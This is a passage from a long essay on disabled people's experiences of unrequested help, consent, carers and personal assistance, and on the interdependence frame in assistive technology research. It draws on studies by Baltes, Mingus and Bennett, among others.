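The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, including the woman's age and impairment, how forcefully the helper acted and how gently the woman replied, and any of these could explain the opposite results. The safest reading is that observers don't punish every refusal, but that a blind person who objects firmly to being grabbed takes a real social risk, even though that is when she has most reason to object.

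*How adults with cerebral palsy successfully confront and cope with ableism* reports 23 examples in which participants confronted ableism and came away satisfied. Some explained their impairment or corrected a mistake, such as the assumption that a support worker was the mother of a disabled woman's child. Others made the offending person uncomfortable or stopped engaging. The researchers asked for successes, so the examples show what can work but not how often.

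Some people avoid having to accept or refuse help by going out less. The American Foundation for the Blind's *What Do You Do When Sighted People Grab Your Arm in Public?* (2016) reprints a letter from a blind cane user to an advice column. Strangers everywhere grab the writer, throwing them off balance, and shout as if the writer were deaf, giving them a headache. The writer knows the strangers mean well but has started staying at home. The columnist advised stepping back and saying clearly, "Please don't touch me", the kind of reply that made Mary seem less warm.

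### Whether complaints put strangers off helping

The most serious objection to campaigns such as #JustAskDontGrab comes from other disabled people. Kavanagh says the most common response she gets from blind people online is that her speaking out will stop anyone ever helping them again. Many blind people sometimes need a stranger's help, for example to find a platform or a bus stop. If strangers come to expect a telling-off for helping, they may walk past, and those who need help most often will lose the most.

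In Blind New World's *When is it OK to offer help?*, a blind woman describes getting onto a subway train with her guide dog. A woman kindly offered her another passenger's seat, and she smiled and declined. A third woman then began berating the one who had offered for speaking on a disabled person's behalf. The writer wished she could have caught the first woman's eye and smiled, because she expected that woman to hesitate before offering help again. She writes that help is already hard to find when everyone is distracted and in a hurry.

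Kavanagh's reply is mainly moral. She says the objection makes disabled people's safety depend on good behaviour, as if they had to put up with being dragged into traffic to earn directions to the platform. She adds that asking nicely hasn't worked. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks she has no right to complain, but it doesn't settle whether complaints reduce the help people get.

A better answer to the practical worry is that people who follow the norm still offer help. The woman on the subway followed it, except that she volunteered somebody else's seat, and the passenger shouted at her for offering. The blind writer accepts the norm and asks strangers never to hesitate to offer, to respect her "no thanks", and to keep their hands off her and her dog. Sense, a British charity for deafblind people, likewise tells readers of *How to guide someone who is blind or partially sighted*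 always to ask and not to be too shy to do so. In the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Unfamiliar doesn't mean unsafe*, a disabled columnist writes that disabled people do need help sometimes, and that the trouble starts when someone steps in without pausing to find out whether help is wanted.

People may remember only one half of a campaign's message, though, and there is some evidence that fear of giving offence does stop people from helping. Before she became disabled, Copley-Woods drove past a man in a manual wheelchair who was struggling through a sudden snowstorm. She didn't want to insult him by offering help. She still remembers the street and wishes she had pulled over. Her worry came from imagining how much she would resent constant help in his place, not from a campaign.

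The severely sight-impaired man in Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova's study turns people down gently so that they will still ask whether the next visually impaired person they meet wants help. The researchers found that their interviewees' refusals did not turn hostile, and they cite Nario-Redmond, Kemerling and Silverman, who suggest that a refusal that goes badly may discourage later offers. His approach is considerate, but it adds to the emotional labour Reeve describes, because he is looking after a stranger's feelings for another visually impaired person's benefit.

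Some people keep their distance from disabled people even when nobody has complained. Another wheelchair user whom Reeve interviewed went to a computing class where the other students left a gap of at least ten feet around him. He thought some feared catching something and others worried he might ask them for help. Publicity had not stopped all the grabbing either. The rucksack incident happened three days before Kavanagh's lecture, about four years after her campaign began.

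All this evidence is anecdotal. Wang and her colleagues measured how much people liked Mary, but did not check whether they would offer help to the next blind person they met. A direct test would show some people a campaign message and others nothing, then record who offers help, who grabs and who walks by. Given the existing evidence, the objection is a plausible warning against shouting at people who politely offer help, but a weak reason to keep quiet about grabbing, because silence also does harm, including to the letter-writer who stays at home.

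### What makes unrequested help welcome

Much research on this subject begins with unwanted help, but Sean Heaslip's 2024 University of British Columbia thesis, *Keep your hands to yourself and use your words*, also allowed for unrequested help that people welcomed. He interviewed 12 people with visual impairments using the enhanced critical incident technique, in which participants describe particular events and say what helped, what hindered and what they wish had happened. This makes it easier to identify which part of an encounter went well or badly than a general question about attitudes would.

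The participants talked mostly about the assumptions people made, consent, and whether helpers were courteous, considerate and respectful. A helper can therefore get a good deal right without knowing anything about blindness. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common welcome help is, but they support the view that how help is offered matters, as well as whether it is needed.

The sight-impaired man in Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova's study found it "so refreshing" when someone offered to help. The researchers recommend what the psychologist Arie Nadler calls negotiated help, in which the two people agree on what the helper will do and the recipient takes part as an equal.

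The agreement also has to cover how the help ends. A man named Dave told RNIB (2024), the British sight loss charity, that a taxi driver grabbed his arm as he got out of the cab and pushed him towards a hospital entrance. Dave may well have wanted to go there, but the driver let go halfway and disappeared, leaving him lost. RNIB's handbook tells guides to explain where things are on arrival and to say goodbye. It also warns against directions such as "over there", which are useless to someone who can't see where the guide is pointing. It suggests using a clock face instead, for example by saying that the bar is at two o'clock.

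### Repeated offers

Even a polite question takes time and attention to answer. If each of the 16 touches Kavanagh counted in an hour had been a polite offer instead, she would have been safer, but she would have had to answer a stranger about every four minutes. Each stranger would have followed the norm of asking first without knowing how many others had already asked.

Copley-Woods suggests that people can cut down on needless offers by imagining that the disabled person isn't disabled, watching for signs of struggle, and offering help if they see any. Someone who did this wouldn't rush to press a lift button. The approach works less well when onlookers misread skill as struggle, as they did when Susan felt for the ground with her foot, but asking someone who doesn't need help does much less harm than grabbing them.

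Shakespeare prefers people to make themselves available and wait until he asks. That suits someone who is comfortable asking and can see who is nearby. It would not suit the wheelchair user who is tired of asking every day, and a blind person may not know that anyone is waiting. No single rule about when to offer will please all of them, but they agree more that a helper who offers should accept the answer.

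In The Urban News' *Interacting with Blind or Partially Sighted People*, a writer with sight loss explains that someone who refuses help once may welcome it another time. A refusal covers only that act at that moment. It is reasonable to ask the same person again at the next flight of stairs, but it pressures her to ask four times while she gets off one bus, as someone did to Susan.

### Imminent danger

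Disabled people who campaign against unwanted touch generally accept that someone may grab a person who is about to step in front of a lorry. Susan makes an exception for life-or-death situations, but points out that being disabled in public isn't one, and that pulling her towards a drop could be. A stranger who thinks a blind person is in danger may be wrong, and suddenly pulling them can put them in danger.

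A spoken warning is often fast enough to keep a blind person out of danger. The Urban News advises calling out to the person with the white cane or guide dog, telling them to stop, and saying what is coming, such as an electric bike. Shouting "Look out!" doesn't help, because a blind person can't tell what to look out for or whether the shout is meant for them. Grabbing someone without asking is therefore justified only in the few cases where a warning would come too late or the person can't hear it. A fair test is whether the stranger would grab a sighted person in the same spot.

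### People who cannot easily answer

A spoken offer doesn't work for someone who can neither hear it nor see the person making it. Deafblind Community Services' *How to safely and respectfully guide someone who is blind or Deafblind* recommends touching the person's hand or shoulder lightly and keeping contact until they respond, because they might otherwise think the touch was accidental. The helper then says who they are and offers help, if necessary by tracing capital letters on the person's palm with a fingertip and pausing between words. This means touching someone without prior consent, but the purpose is to ask, and the helper still has to wait for an answer before moving them.

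The same organisation teaches an emergency signal in which a helper traces a large X on the deafblind person's back. It means that they must leave at once and that the explanation will come later. The signal works because the person has already learned what it means. They have in effect consented in advance to one kind of urgent help, whereas a stranger who grabs them without explanation has no such consent.

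Some people need more time before they can understand an offer. After Kavanagh's lecture, a questioner who had trained to work with deafblind children described an exercise in which she played the child, wearing a blindfold and ear defenders. Her partner put a coat on her to tell her that they were going for a walk, and she found it so intrusive that she still cringed at the memory. Kavanagh objected to simulating disability and pointed out that many deafblind children have some sight or hearing. She recommended offering every form of communication a child might be able to use, and gradually building up the link between an object and an activity.

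She knew of a young person whose carers kept handing over a pair of shoes to mean "we're going outside". Nobody had ever helped the young person connect the shoes with going out, so they just experienced someone pushing an object at them. Until they understood what the shoes meant, they couldn't agree to the walk or refuse it. Kavanagh argues that when touch is the only way to reach someone, their consent to it matters even more.

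## Help from carers and paid assistants

Refusing help from a carer is harder than refusing it from a stranger on the pavement. A disabled person will probably never see the stranger again, but someone who needs help to get out of bed will see the same carer the next morning and has to avoid annoying them. Carers also stop asking after a few weeks, once they know the routine, and their own pace and idea of safety can then determine how the day goes.

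### When refusing is risky

Many disabled people first experience help as children, from adults who don't accept a refusal. Dow (2024) observes in *Forced Intimacy* that non-disabled children usually learn they can say no to someone who makes them uncomfortable. Dow, who has cerebral palsy, went through three operations and many physical therapy sessions with very little idea why. In the speech *“Disability Justice” is Simply Another Term for Love* (2018), Mia Mingus, an American writer and disability activist, recalls mornings when adults made her put on a painful brace over blisters that were still raw.

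As an adult, Mingus has no paid attendants and relies on friends, colleagues and strangers. In her essay *Feeling the Weight*, she writes that people have held help over her head or treated it as a reward for good behaviour. She has excused racism and homophobia in people whose help she couldn't do without. She has sometimes arranged things so that people helped her without knowing it. While Robert, the wheelchair user who puts on a false smile for people at shop doors, has to keep it up for only a few seconds, Mingus has had to manage the feelings of people she loves, sometimes by hiding parts of herself from them.

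The danger can be physical too. *The Hands That Haunt Us*, an essay in the online magazine Catapult, argues that most people who abuse disabled people are known to them, and that some are carers. It describes lack of consent as "a condition for staying alive" for some people. They may have to choose between putting up with a carer and going without food or medication.

In residential care, the penalty for refusing is often smaller and may be unintended. The homes in *Care Home Life and Identity*, a case study, had set times for waking, meals and bed. A resident named Louis asked to sleep in one day and reportedly got no breakfast, because breakfast time had passed and the staff were busy. A worker at another of the homes said staff ask new residents what they like to do, and gave the example of Ruth, who likes to get up at about a quarter to seven.

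Ruth's early mornings depend on standing consent, which is permission given once for a kind of help. Situational consent is permission for a particular act at a particular moment. Daily help needs a lot of standing consent because few people want to be asked before each sleeve and sock. But people's wishes and bodies change. If Ruth wakes up tired one day and wants to stay in bed, a carer who relies on what she said when she moved in will get her up anyway, believing she has agreed to it.

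### The personal assistance model

The independent living movement's solution was to put the disabled person in charge of the worker. Under personal assistance, a public programme or other funder typically pays for a number of hours of help. The disabled person chooses the worker, trains them, sets their hours, tells them what to do and can dismiss them. When an agency or a care home supplies the help, a manager makes most of those decisions, and the worker has to satisfy the manager first.

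This arrangement partly reverses the norm of asking before helping. A stranger has to offer help and wait for an answer, but a personal assistant expects instructions, so the disabled person speaks first. She can agree in advance to a whole morning routine and change it later, for example if a shoulder problem gets worse. Because she can dismiss the assistant, it is also harder for the assistant to ignore a refusal.

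Paula used an attendant to save hours of dressing before work, which shows how well the model can work. Other research supports her reasoning. *An Autonomy-Perspective on the Design of Assistive Technology* (2019), which draws on interviews, focus groups and observations with 15 people who have multiple sclerosis, describes participants managing a limited daily reserve of energy. Handing over a task can leave more of that energy for something else. Research reviewed in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) also found that some wheelchair users prefer a carer to a device because using the device takes more effort than it is worth.

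Technology has replaced assistants in some tasks much more than in others, and people still depend on assistants most for the tasks where help is most intrusive. *Freedom to Choose* (2022) reports interviews with people with upper-body impairments about their daily activities. Only one participant needed an assistant to use the phone, while ten used technology for it. For using the toilet, 12 needed an assistant and three used technology. For bathing, ten needed an assistant and two used technology.

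Disabled people who rely on carers or paid assistants may have someone nearby for much of the day. The 55 powered wheelchair users interviewed for *Fluid Independence* (2026), from ten American states, received between one and 24 hours of help a day, with an average of 8.7. People who receive that much help have little privacy. People with physical disabilities interviewed for *Assistive technology in the home is choice and control, it’s freedom* valued devices partly because the devices let them spend time alone and ask for help less often. They also needed backups, since a power cut or lost internet connection could cause a serious problem.

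Dow's school district employed the aides who helped her at school, and her mother found her care assistants until she was 20. Dow writes that most of them were wonderful, but they were still strangers at first. She now chooses her own assistants, but even under this model she has to hire someone she doesn't know and let them help her shower, dress and use the toilet. She sometimes wonders what it would be like to do those things in complete privacy.

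The power to dismiss an assistant also depends on finding a replacement. A person who dismisses an assistant on Friday night still needs help getting up on Saturday, so where workers are scarce she may keep an assistant she would rather dismiss. The model doesn't help people like Mingus, who have no paid assistants.

### Forced intimacy and access intimacy

Mingus calls what Dow describes "forced intimacy". *Forced Intimacy: An Ableist Norm* (2017) defines it as the common, daily experience of disabled people having to share personal parts of themselves to survive. It includes unwanted touch, as when men she doesn't know push her wheelchair through airports while making offensive comments, or when the only arm she can lean on belongs to someone she doesn't want to touch. It also includes having to stay emotionally close to people to get good help from them.

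Forced intimacy can involve having to answer questions. Mingus complains about organisers who publish nothing about an event's accessibility but put an "accessibility needs" box on the registration form. Because she doesn't know whether there are stairs, she would have to list every need she might have. The organisers have asked before helping, but have still left most of the work and disclosure to her. If they described the building first, she could mention only the needs that were relevant.

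Linton (2025), a performer who uses a wheelchair, applies the term to working in theatre. Linton has had to describe a bowel routine to strangers to get suitable housing for a job. When the only lift from the dressing rooms to the stage broke down during a show, people hurriedly carried Linton up a stairway in the wheelchair, which they had never practised. The others treated this as cheerful improvisation, but Linton found it unsafe. Linton needed to reach the stage, so Linton objects to how the helpers did it and to the lack of any real choice.

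In *Access Intimacy: The Missing Link* (2011), Mingus describes the opposite experience, access intimacy, as an "elusive, hard to describe feeling" that someone understands her access needs. It can develop over years or appear at once with a stranger. Some of the people she has felt it with most deeply were non-disabled and had never studied disability politics. She contrasts it with obligatory access, in which the helper counts the seconds until the help is over. With such helpers, she has sometimes been too afraid to say what she couldn't do, and has been badly hurt from pushing herself too hard.

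Access intimacy, as Mingus describes it, is compatible with asking, even if the best helper seems to just know what to do. She writes that with many other disabled people she doesn't have to justify needing help, but that they may not even know each other's access needs, so she may still have to tell them what to do. One of her examples of access intimacy is a sense of familiarity that makes it possible to ask for help.

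Unrequested help is sometimes welcome. *Accessibility, Access Intimacy, and Forced Intimacy* (Stimpunks, 2023) describes neuropsychiatrists who noticed the writer's sensory needs and met them without being asked. The doctors had relevant knowledge and helped quietly, as if it were no big deal, and the writer was relieved. But only the person receiving help can say whether access intimacy exists, and a carer who feels sure of understanding someone may have stopped checking.

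Mingus also says that access intimacy is hard to build when it doesn't happen by itself. It takes trust and practice, and waiting for it can mean turning down poor help and getting less help. People who can't manage with less help will have to accept it from someone who doesn't understand them.

### What Margret Baltes saw in nursing homes

These accounts come from people who could write about the help they received. The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues instead recorded what staff and residents did in nursing homes, where many people can't choose their helpers. Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, observed 17 staff and 36 residents daily for 23 days. They recorded behaviours in sequence to see which ones usually followed which.

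They classed residents' behaviour as independent or dependent, and staff behaviour by which of the two it supported. For instance, a resident who buttons her own cardigan is acting independently, and a nurse who takes over the buttons is supporting dependence. The observers recorded 1,428 behaviours, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. Residents most often did things for themselves, but staff most often supported dependence.

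When residents acted dependently, staff most often responded by supporting that dependence. When residents acted independently, staff were still more likely to support dependence than independence. So a resident who had started buttoning her own clothes was more likely to have someone take over than to be encouraged.

*On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, by Baltes and colleagues, repeated and extended the first study. The researchers observed 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. When residents acted dependently in looking after themselves, other people consistently responded with support. When residents looked after themselves independently, no particular response followed, whereas in the first study staff often took over. In both studies, residents who managed alone got little encouragement for it.

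In this pattern, needing help is the most reliable way to get someone's attention. A lonely resident therefore has a reason to leave her cardigan undone even if she can do it up herself. Psychologists call this reinforcement, meaning that a behaviour becomes more common because of what follows it.

The observations show which response followed which behaviour, but they alone can't prove that staff made residents more dependent, because staff might respond differently to frailer people. The causal explanation is more plausible because the patterns in the second study were similar whatever the residents' health, sex or length of stay. Earlier findings cited by Barton and colleagues also support it, since they showed that residents' dependent and independent behaviour could be changed, and so depended partly on how others responded. The residents in the 1980 study still kept doing things for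 themselves without much support from staff, and the researchers suggested that the residents' own satisfaction, or people other than staff, kept them going.

Baltes later worked with Hans-Werner Wahl on what they called dependency-support scripts, in which carers treat older people as needing help whether or not they do. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a recent paper on the social side of ageing, cites this work as strong evidence that staff can create a need for help by assuming it exists.

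Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) found similar behaviour in the Netherlands nearly 40 years after the first study. *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia* reports 1,815 structured observations of morning care, covering 55 residents on eight wards. Staff gave residents only limited support in making choices, and individual workers took over tasks regardless of how well a resident could choose. All these residents had dementia, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the first study.

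### How too much help removes a skill

Washing, dressing and moving from a wheelchair to a bed take practice. When a carer takes over, the person practises less and becomes slower and weaker, which gives the carer more reason to take over next time. Many staff know this, and one said "If you don't use it, you lose it" in *Promoting resident thriving in nursing homes*.

In *Look at me!*, a study of help with eating in long-term neurological care, a resident named Angelica said that another resident, Darren, could feed himself with a little assistance at his elbow, but some people didn't let him because it took too long. Another man on the unit was now eating on his own because people had encouraged him.

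A device can have the same effect without a carer. *Depending on Independence* (Fussenegger and Spiel, 2022) describes the assistive technology that Felix Fussenegger uses every day. He has a high spinal cord injury and is paralysed from about the shoulders down. He had worked hard to learn to transfer between his wheelchair and his bed. A device that holds the wheelchair in place then made the transfer easier, and he gradually lost the ability to do it without the device. He found out only when the device broke. Every transfer had gone well until then, so he would have had no sign in his daily routine that he was losing the skill.

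Poor technology once had the opposite effect on him. In 2003 his speech recognition software worked so badly that he retrained his handwriting, and he believes today's better software would not have pushed him to do that. He also describes a winter night when his smart thermostats failed. He couldn't control the heating and had to keep adjusting the windows until help came in the morning.

This is one man's account, so it can't show how often devices erode skills, but it does show how someone can lose an ability without anybody deciding that he should. Such a loss is sometimes worth accepting. Paula might reasonably have let her dressing get slower in exchange for a job and a social life. Withholding help to preserve a skill would repeat the approach of the professionals who told people that they must always climb the stairs. Even the "kind gentle nudges" that a nursing home worker recommends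 could turn into that kind of pressure. If someone had warned Fussenegger, he could have weighed the easier transfer against the skill and practised occasionally without the device.

### Time, safety and judgement

Carers often take over because they are short of time. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, a study in Hunan, China, workers said that letting a resident do something alone means explaining each step repeatedly, staying close in case of an accident, steadying the equipment and cleaning up afterwards. One said staff can bathe a resident very quickly if they do it themselves. Another, who looked after six residents, could help them practise walking once a week at most, by taking them in turn.

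Staff elsewhere say much the same. In *Promoting the Physical Activity of Older Adults in Institutional Long‐Term Care*, a nurse said of letting residents do things themselves, "Of course it takes more time." *What do we know about nursing practice*, a review of research on the care of older people, includes a study in which nurses on short-staffed wards put incontinence pads on continent residents, though they knew this went against what they themselves called best practice. Baltes's observers could see a nurse take over but not why. These interviews suggest that the nurse may have known the resident could manage.

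Workers have an obvious motive to blame staffing, and staffing doesn't explain everything, since asking a resident which of two shirts she wants takes a few seconds. But the workload is a real constraint, and it is unfair to assume that a hurried carer thinks disabled people are incapable.

Carers' duty to keep people safe also encourages them to step in, and a cautious carer can do a good deal of harm while preventing accidents. A carer may have to explain to a manager and a family why a resident fell while walking alone, but if the resident's legs weaken over a year because somebody always brings the wheelchair, there is no single event to explain.

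Managers can change some of this. In *Impact of a Nursing Intervention on Physical Activity and Independence*, Bleijlevens, den Ouden and colleagues (2024) worked with 134 staff and 104 residents in four nursing homes to change the breakfast routine. Residents had been given ready-made sandwiches with no choice, and the staff greatly changed this routine. Residents can have more choice and still accept help. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, which combines results from many studies, found that residents who felt more autonomous were more willing to rely on staff. Research it cites suggests that people who are ashamed of their impairments seek less help.

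The personal assistance model assumes that the disabled person can give instructions, but the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive impairments, holds that some people will always need others to judge for them. A carer who waited for a clear yes before acting might leave such a person hungry. As Yildiz and Gerling explain, Kittay objects to theories of justice that tie dignity to independence. She wants justice to start from the fact that people depend on one another unequally, and for the same reason she is wary of some talk about interdependence.

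Kittay is right that some people could not employ personal assistants, however patiently they were asked. But her argument applies to people who can't make a particular judgement, and carers can easily extend it wrongly to people who can make the judgement but can't express it. The 14 staff interviewed for *Care for older adults with disabilities in Long Term Care Facility* closely associated physical dependency with cognitive decline. One worker distinguished residents who answer for themselves from those who have no way of answering, whom staff help out of habit. Restaurant staff made a similar mistake when they gave a menu to everyone at the table except Lukas.

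### Asking someone who speaks slowly or not at all

To ask someone who cannot rely on speech, a carer first has to learn how she already says yes and no. She may nod, blink, look towards what she wants, point to letters on a board or use a device that speaks for her. The carer then asks one thing at a time, in a form she can answer. If she answers by blinking, for example, the carer can ask "The blue shirt?" rather than "What would you like to wear?" The carer also has to wait for the answer, perhaps much longer than usual in conversation, because someone spelling out words with her eyes may need a minute for a short sentence. If the carer guesses the end of the sentence to save time, the person needs a chance to say that the guess is wrong.

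A person can also direct a task that she can't do herself. An occupational therapist in *Look at me!* recommends giving people some choice about what they eat next, even if they can't lift a spoon. A carer can hold the spoon where the person can see it and wait for her to open her mouth. If she keeps her mouth closed or turns her head away, the carer can assume she is refusing that spoonful and find out whether she wants something else, a rest or no more food.

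Some people have no reliable signal for yes or no, so their carers have to judge what they want. Carers can base that judgement on what makes the person relax or pull away, compare notes with people who have known the person for years, and write down what they learn so that a new carer doesn't have to start again.

Someone who communicates slowly may prefer to settle much of the routine in advance and save her effort for what changes from day to day. She and her carers then need to agree on a quick signal for "stop", because a carer may finish before she can spell out an objection letter by letter.

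## The interdependence frame in assistive technology research

A woman who works out a morning routine with her carers, and agrees on a signal for "stop", does part of the work of getting herself up. Assistive technology researchers long paid little attention to this kind of work. In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018) proposed studying it through an interdependence frame, which treats access as something that people, devices and surroundings produce together. Researchers use the frame to decide what to look at and what counts as success, so no single experiment could prove it wrong. The idea spread widely enough that Yildiz and Gerling devoted their 2026 review to rethinking it.

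### Devices that take the place of people

Bennett and her co-authors criticized their field's habit of making independence the goal and taking it to mean doing a task without anyone else. By that standard, a device succeeded to the extent that it removed other people from the task. In the summary of a talk, Branham gave the example of a wearable device that directs a blind person through an airport, turn by turn, and counts as a success because it replaces a sighted guide. But in her research in homes, workplaces and public places, Branham had found that disabled people often work with others to get things done, and often want that collaboration for its own sake.

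In her doctoral dissertation, *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design*, Bennett (2020) recounts that the American disability rights movement of the 1960s and 1970s demanded independence in opposition to institutions, which restricted where disabled people could go and sometimes abused them. Accessibility researchers adopted this goal and built devices to increase independence. Bennett, who is blind, warns that this way of thinking can give the technology all the credit for access and make disabled people look like passive recipients.

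Her criticism applies mainly to the professionals' meaning of independence, and much less to the activists' meaning, which is control. A blind traveller who decides to bring a friend with her to the airport controls her journey, even though she would fail a test that required her to travel alone.

Later papers made related complaints. In *Living Disability Theory*, Hofmann and colleagues (2020) accept that problem-solving research can do a lot of good, but argue that it misses much of the relationship between disability and technology. In *The Care Work of Access*, Bennett, Rosner and Taylor object that work on AI and assistive technology often puts completing the task ahead of things such as expressions of care.

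### The myth of independence

The 2018 proposal draws on activists' writing and on disability studies, the academic study of disability as a social and political matter. It takes Alison Kafer's political/relational model from disability studies. In this model, disability arises from the way people, places and technologies interact, rather than being located in a person's body or a building. When a wheelchair user reaches a flight of steps, the problem is her legs under the medical model and the steps under the social model. Kafer's model also includes the chair, anyone else there, and what they all do next.

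The activists belonged to the disability justice movement, which developed in the San Francisco Bay Area among disabled people who were mostly also queer, transgender, or people of colour. Bennett reports that they argued government programmes, such as rehabilitation for veterans after the Second World War, had mostly met the needs of white disabled people, leaving others to rely on one another. Sins Invalid, a performance project in the movement, advises groups to share routes home for safety and to divide access tasks by what each member does well.

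Feministing's *The “myth of independence”* (2010) quotes Mia Mingus, one of the movement's best-known writers, who also wrote about forced intimacy. She says that she does not desire independence and wants communities that are "collectively interdependent". In *Access Intimacy, Interdependence and Disability Justice*, a lecture at San Francisco State University, Mingus (2017) argues that independence is a myth because everyone relies on other people. Somebody else made the clothes her listeners were wearing and the buses they rode, and none of them grew all their own food. Bennett and her co-authors make the same point with roads, electricity and glasses. Non-disabled people depend on these all day without the stigma attached to the things disabled people depend on.

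Mingus also objects that seeming independent carries prestige, which makes people strive to seem so and hide the help they get. Bennett writes that academia rewards disabled people for acting as if they had done everything alone, and that the people who helped them then don't get the credit they are due. In her own acknowledgements, she credits people who formatted her documents, assembled tiny pieces of hardware and went through photographs and video with her.

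Mingus's argument is only partly fair as a criticism of the disability rights movement. Heumann and Ratzka also rejected the myth of independence, but their solution was the paid personal assistant, and Mingus doesn't have one. Her argument is stronger as a complaint about who gets to have control than as a correction of what the movement meant by "independence."

She says that living interdependently "does not always feel revolutionary or enjoyable", and that interdependence is especially hard to build with people she needs in order to survive but who don't need her. She uses the term access intimacy for the times when it works, and calls it "interdependence in action".

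Stacey Milbern, another leader of the movement, helped lead disabled people's efforts during the 2019 California wildfires, when power companies shut off electricity. They organised to pay for generators and air purifiers and hand them out to those who needed them to breathe. Bennett reports that Milbern deplored the way people romanticised interdependence, because admiring neighbours who help each other lets institutions avoid responsibility for the emergency.

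### Relations between people, devices and surroundings

Bennett and her co-authors divided their frame into four parts. One shifts attention from what a person can do to the relations between people, technologies and surroundings. Bennett's dissertation illustrates this with a ball game that she and a colleague filmed. William has a visual impairment and can see large objects and colours within a few feet. Jason, who is sighted, works as his guide under a government scheme. They were preparing to help at a sports event for visually impaired children.

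They began by tapping a yellow ball as they handed it back and forth. Then William stepped back and threw it, and Jason caught it about two metres away. Jason threw it back with some spin and William dropped it. He asked to try again, and a few moments later he caught it.

Bennett concludes that the capacity to throw and catch came about between the two men and belonged to neither alone. That seems too strong for Jason, who could presumably catch a ball from anyone, but it fits William much better. William's catch depended on the ball's size and colour, the distance, and the words and movements the two men used to show each other they were ready. With the same eyesight, he would probably have missed a small grey ball thrown without warning from across the room.

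### Giving and receiving help at the same time

Researchers who expect one helper and one recipient can miss help that goes in several directions at once. The 2018 paper describes William shopping with his partner, Emily, who has had very little sight since birth, and her guide dog. The dissertation describes them looking for the way out of a pharmacy.

Emily asked William three times whether he wanted her to find the door, until he said, "Yeah, go on then." She told the dog, Jazz, to find it, and Jazz led them through the aisles. Along the way, William worked out that they had come to the perfumes. When Jazz stopped, Emily thought the door was stuck. William could tell it wasn't automatic, walked round her, opened it and held it for her.

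An observer who saw only the last few seconds would say that a man was helping a blind woman through a door, while one who saw only the walk down the aisle would say that she was helping him. Both would be right, but neither account explains how they got out of the shop. Emily also followed the norm of asking before helping, more patiently than most strangers do.

The 2018 paper contains a clearer example of two people helping each other at the same time. Of three colleagues in a government workplace, one was blind, one was hard of hearing and one used a wheelchair. Abby pushed Crissy's wheelchair while Crissy described what was around them. Unlike a stranger who pushes a wheelchair unasked, Abby had an arrangement with Crissy.

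### The work disabled people do to create access

Abby spent six years building relationships with her non-disabled colleagues before a whole team began to produce PDFs that disabled people could read. Someone who tested whether Abby could open a particular file would record a success and credit the software or the team. Bennett and her co-authors want researchers to notice the work Abby did to build those relationships.

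Their other main case is the 2017 Disability March, an online alternative set up by disabled women who could not take part in the Women's March on foot. The organisers already knew how to make it accessible, for example by always adding written descriptions to images for people who use screen readers. Disabled people were providing access here, whereas most accounts of accessibility treat them only as its recipients. Their march also exposed the original march's assumptions about who could attend.

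Other people can easily take the credit for such work. OXO, a kitchenware company, tells customers that its founder, Sam Farber, created a comfortable vegetable peeler because his wife, Betsey, struggled with an ordinary one. Bennett had often repeated the story herself before Liz Jackson, a disabled design activist, interviewed Betsey Farber, a retired architect with arthritis. Betsey Farber said that making the tools comfortable to hold had been her idea, and that she expected to be remembered for having arthritis.

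*AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes job seekers who build networks of people they trust for help. They also find ways around inaccessible systems, and these workarounds benefit others too.

Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers who look through the phone's camera, and researchers disagree about whether it recognises the work blind people do. Bennett and her co-authors criticise it for presenting blind people as mere requesters, although they have to aim the camera and explain what they need to know. A later paper on sighted guides praises the app as a compelling example of people working together. Both can be right, since a service can depend on blind people's skill and still describe them as the ones being helped.

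Recognizing disabled people's ingenuity has a drawback, which participants raised in workshops Bennett ran on things disabled people had made or adapted for themselves. Carrie, a wheelchair user who had described using a stool as a lower surface for cooking, did not want to be making stools for herself forever. She said that being a designer "feels like a job title I don't want" and wanted somebody else to do the designing. If researchers praise disabled people's ingenuity without asking why they needed it, they may end up excusing kitchens with surfaces too high for wheelchair users.

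### Rankings of people by ability

The interdependence frame also challenges the ranking of people by what they can do, with non-disabled people at the top. The three colleagues in the government office divided tasks by who was good at what. Neither Crissy's sight nor Abby's ability to walk put one in charge of the other.

Such rankings can return even between friends. Bennett filmed Joseph, who is completely blind, and Gwen, his long-time sighted guide, as they took a trolley back to a church that had lent them tables. Gwen led from the front, opened doors and gave short instructions, such as "straight ahead" and "turn right", while Joseph mostly pushed. They then loaded more tables onto the trolley and started wheeling it out again, though they didn't need to. Joseph asked, "Where are we going with this?" Gwen laughed and said that the trolley went in the corner.

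Bennett reads Joseph's question as a kind way to point out the mistake, though he may just have wanted to know. She approves of much in this scene, including the care they took with each other. But Gwen did the sensing and turned it into instructions, which left Joseph little to do except follow them. He might have contributed what he could hear and feel if they had made room for it. Bennett concludes that the work of creating access can itself be ableist.

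The conclusion is reasonable as a general warning, but one short clip is weak evidence that anything went wrong between these two. As Bennett acknowledges, a sighted person's instructions are a quick way to get a loaded trolley through two doors. Nothing in the transcript suggests that Joseph wanted to do it differently.

### A complement to independence

Bennett and colleagues write that they developed the interdependence frame to complement the traditional focus on independence, and call it "one possible orientation to, not a prescription for" research and design. Lee, Feldner and colleagues, for example, combined it with the Human Activity Assistive Technology model, an established account of how people use devices in their activities, to study a device's physical and social effects together.

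There are good reasons to keep both the independence and interdependence frames. Bennett and her co-authors worry that technology designed to eliminate human help may also eliminate human contact that people value. Copley-Woods enjoyed having a shopper get the aspirin down for her, and a robot arm would have removed that contact. Robert, however, used to put on a false smile for people at shop doors until a supermarket installed automatic ones. For him, removing other people from the task was the right measure of success. A designer has to find out whether users value the contact a device would remove.

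### A navigation aid for two people

Suppose a blind woman is walking through an airport to her gate with a sighted friend, and engineers want to build a device that would help.

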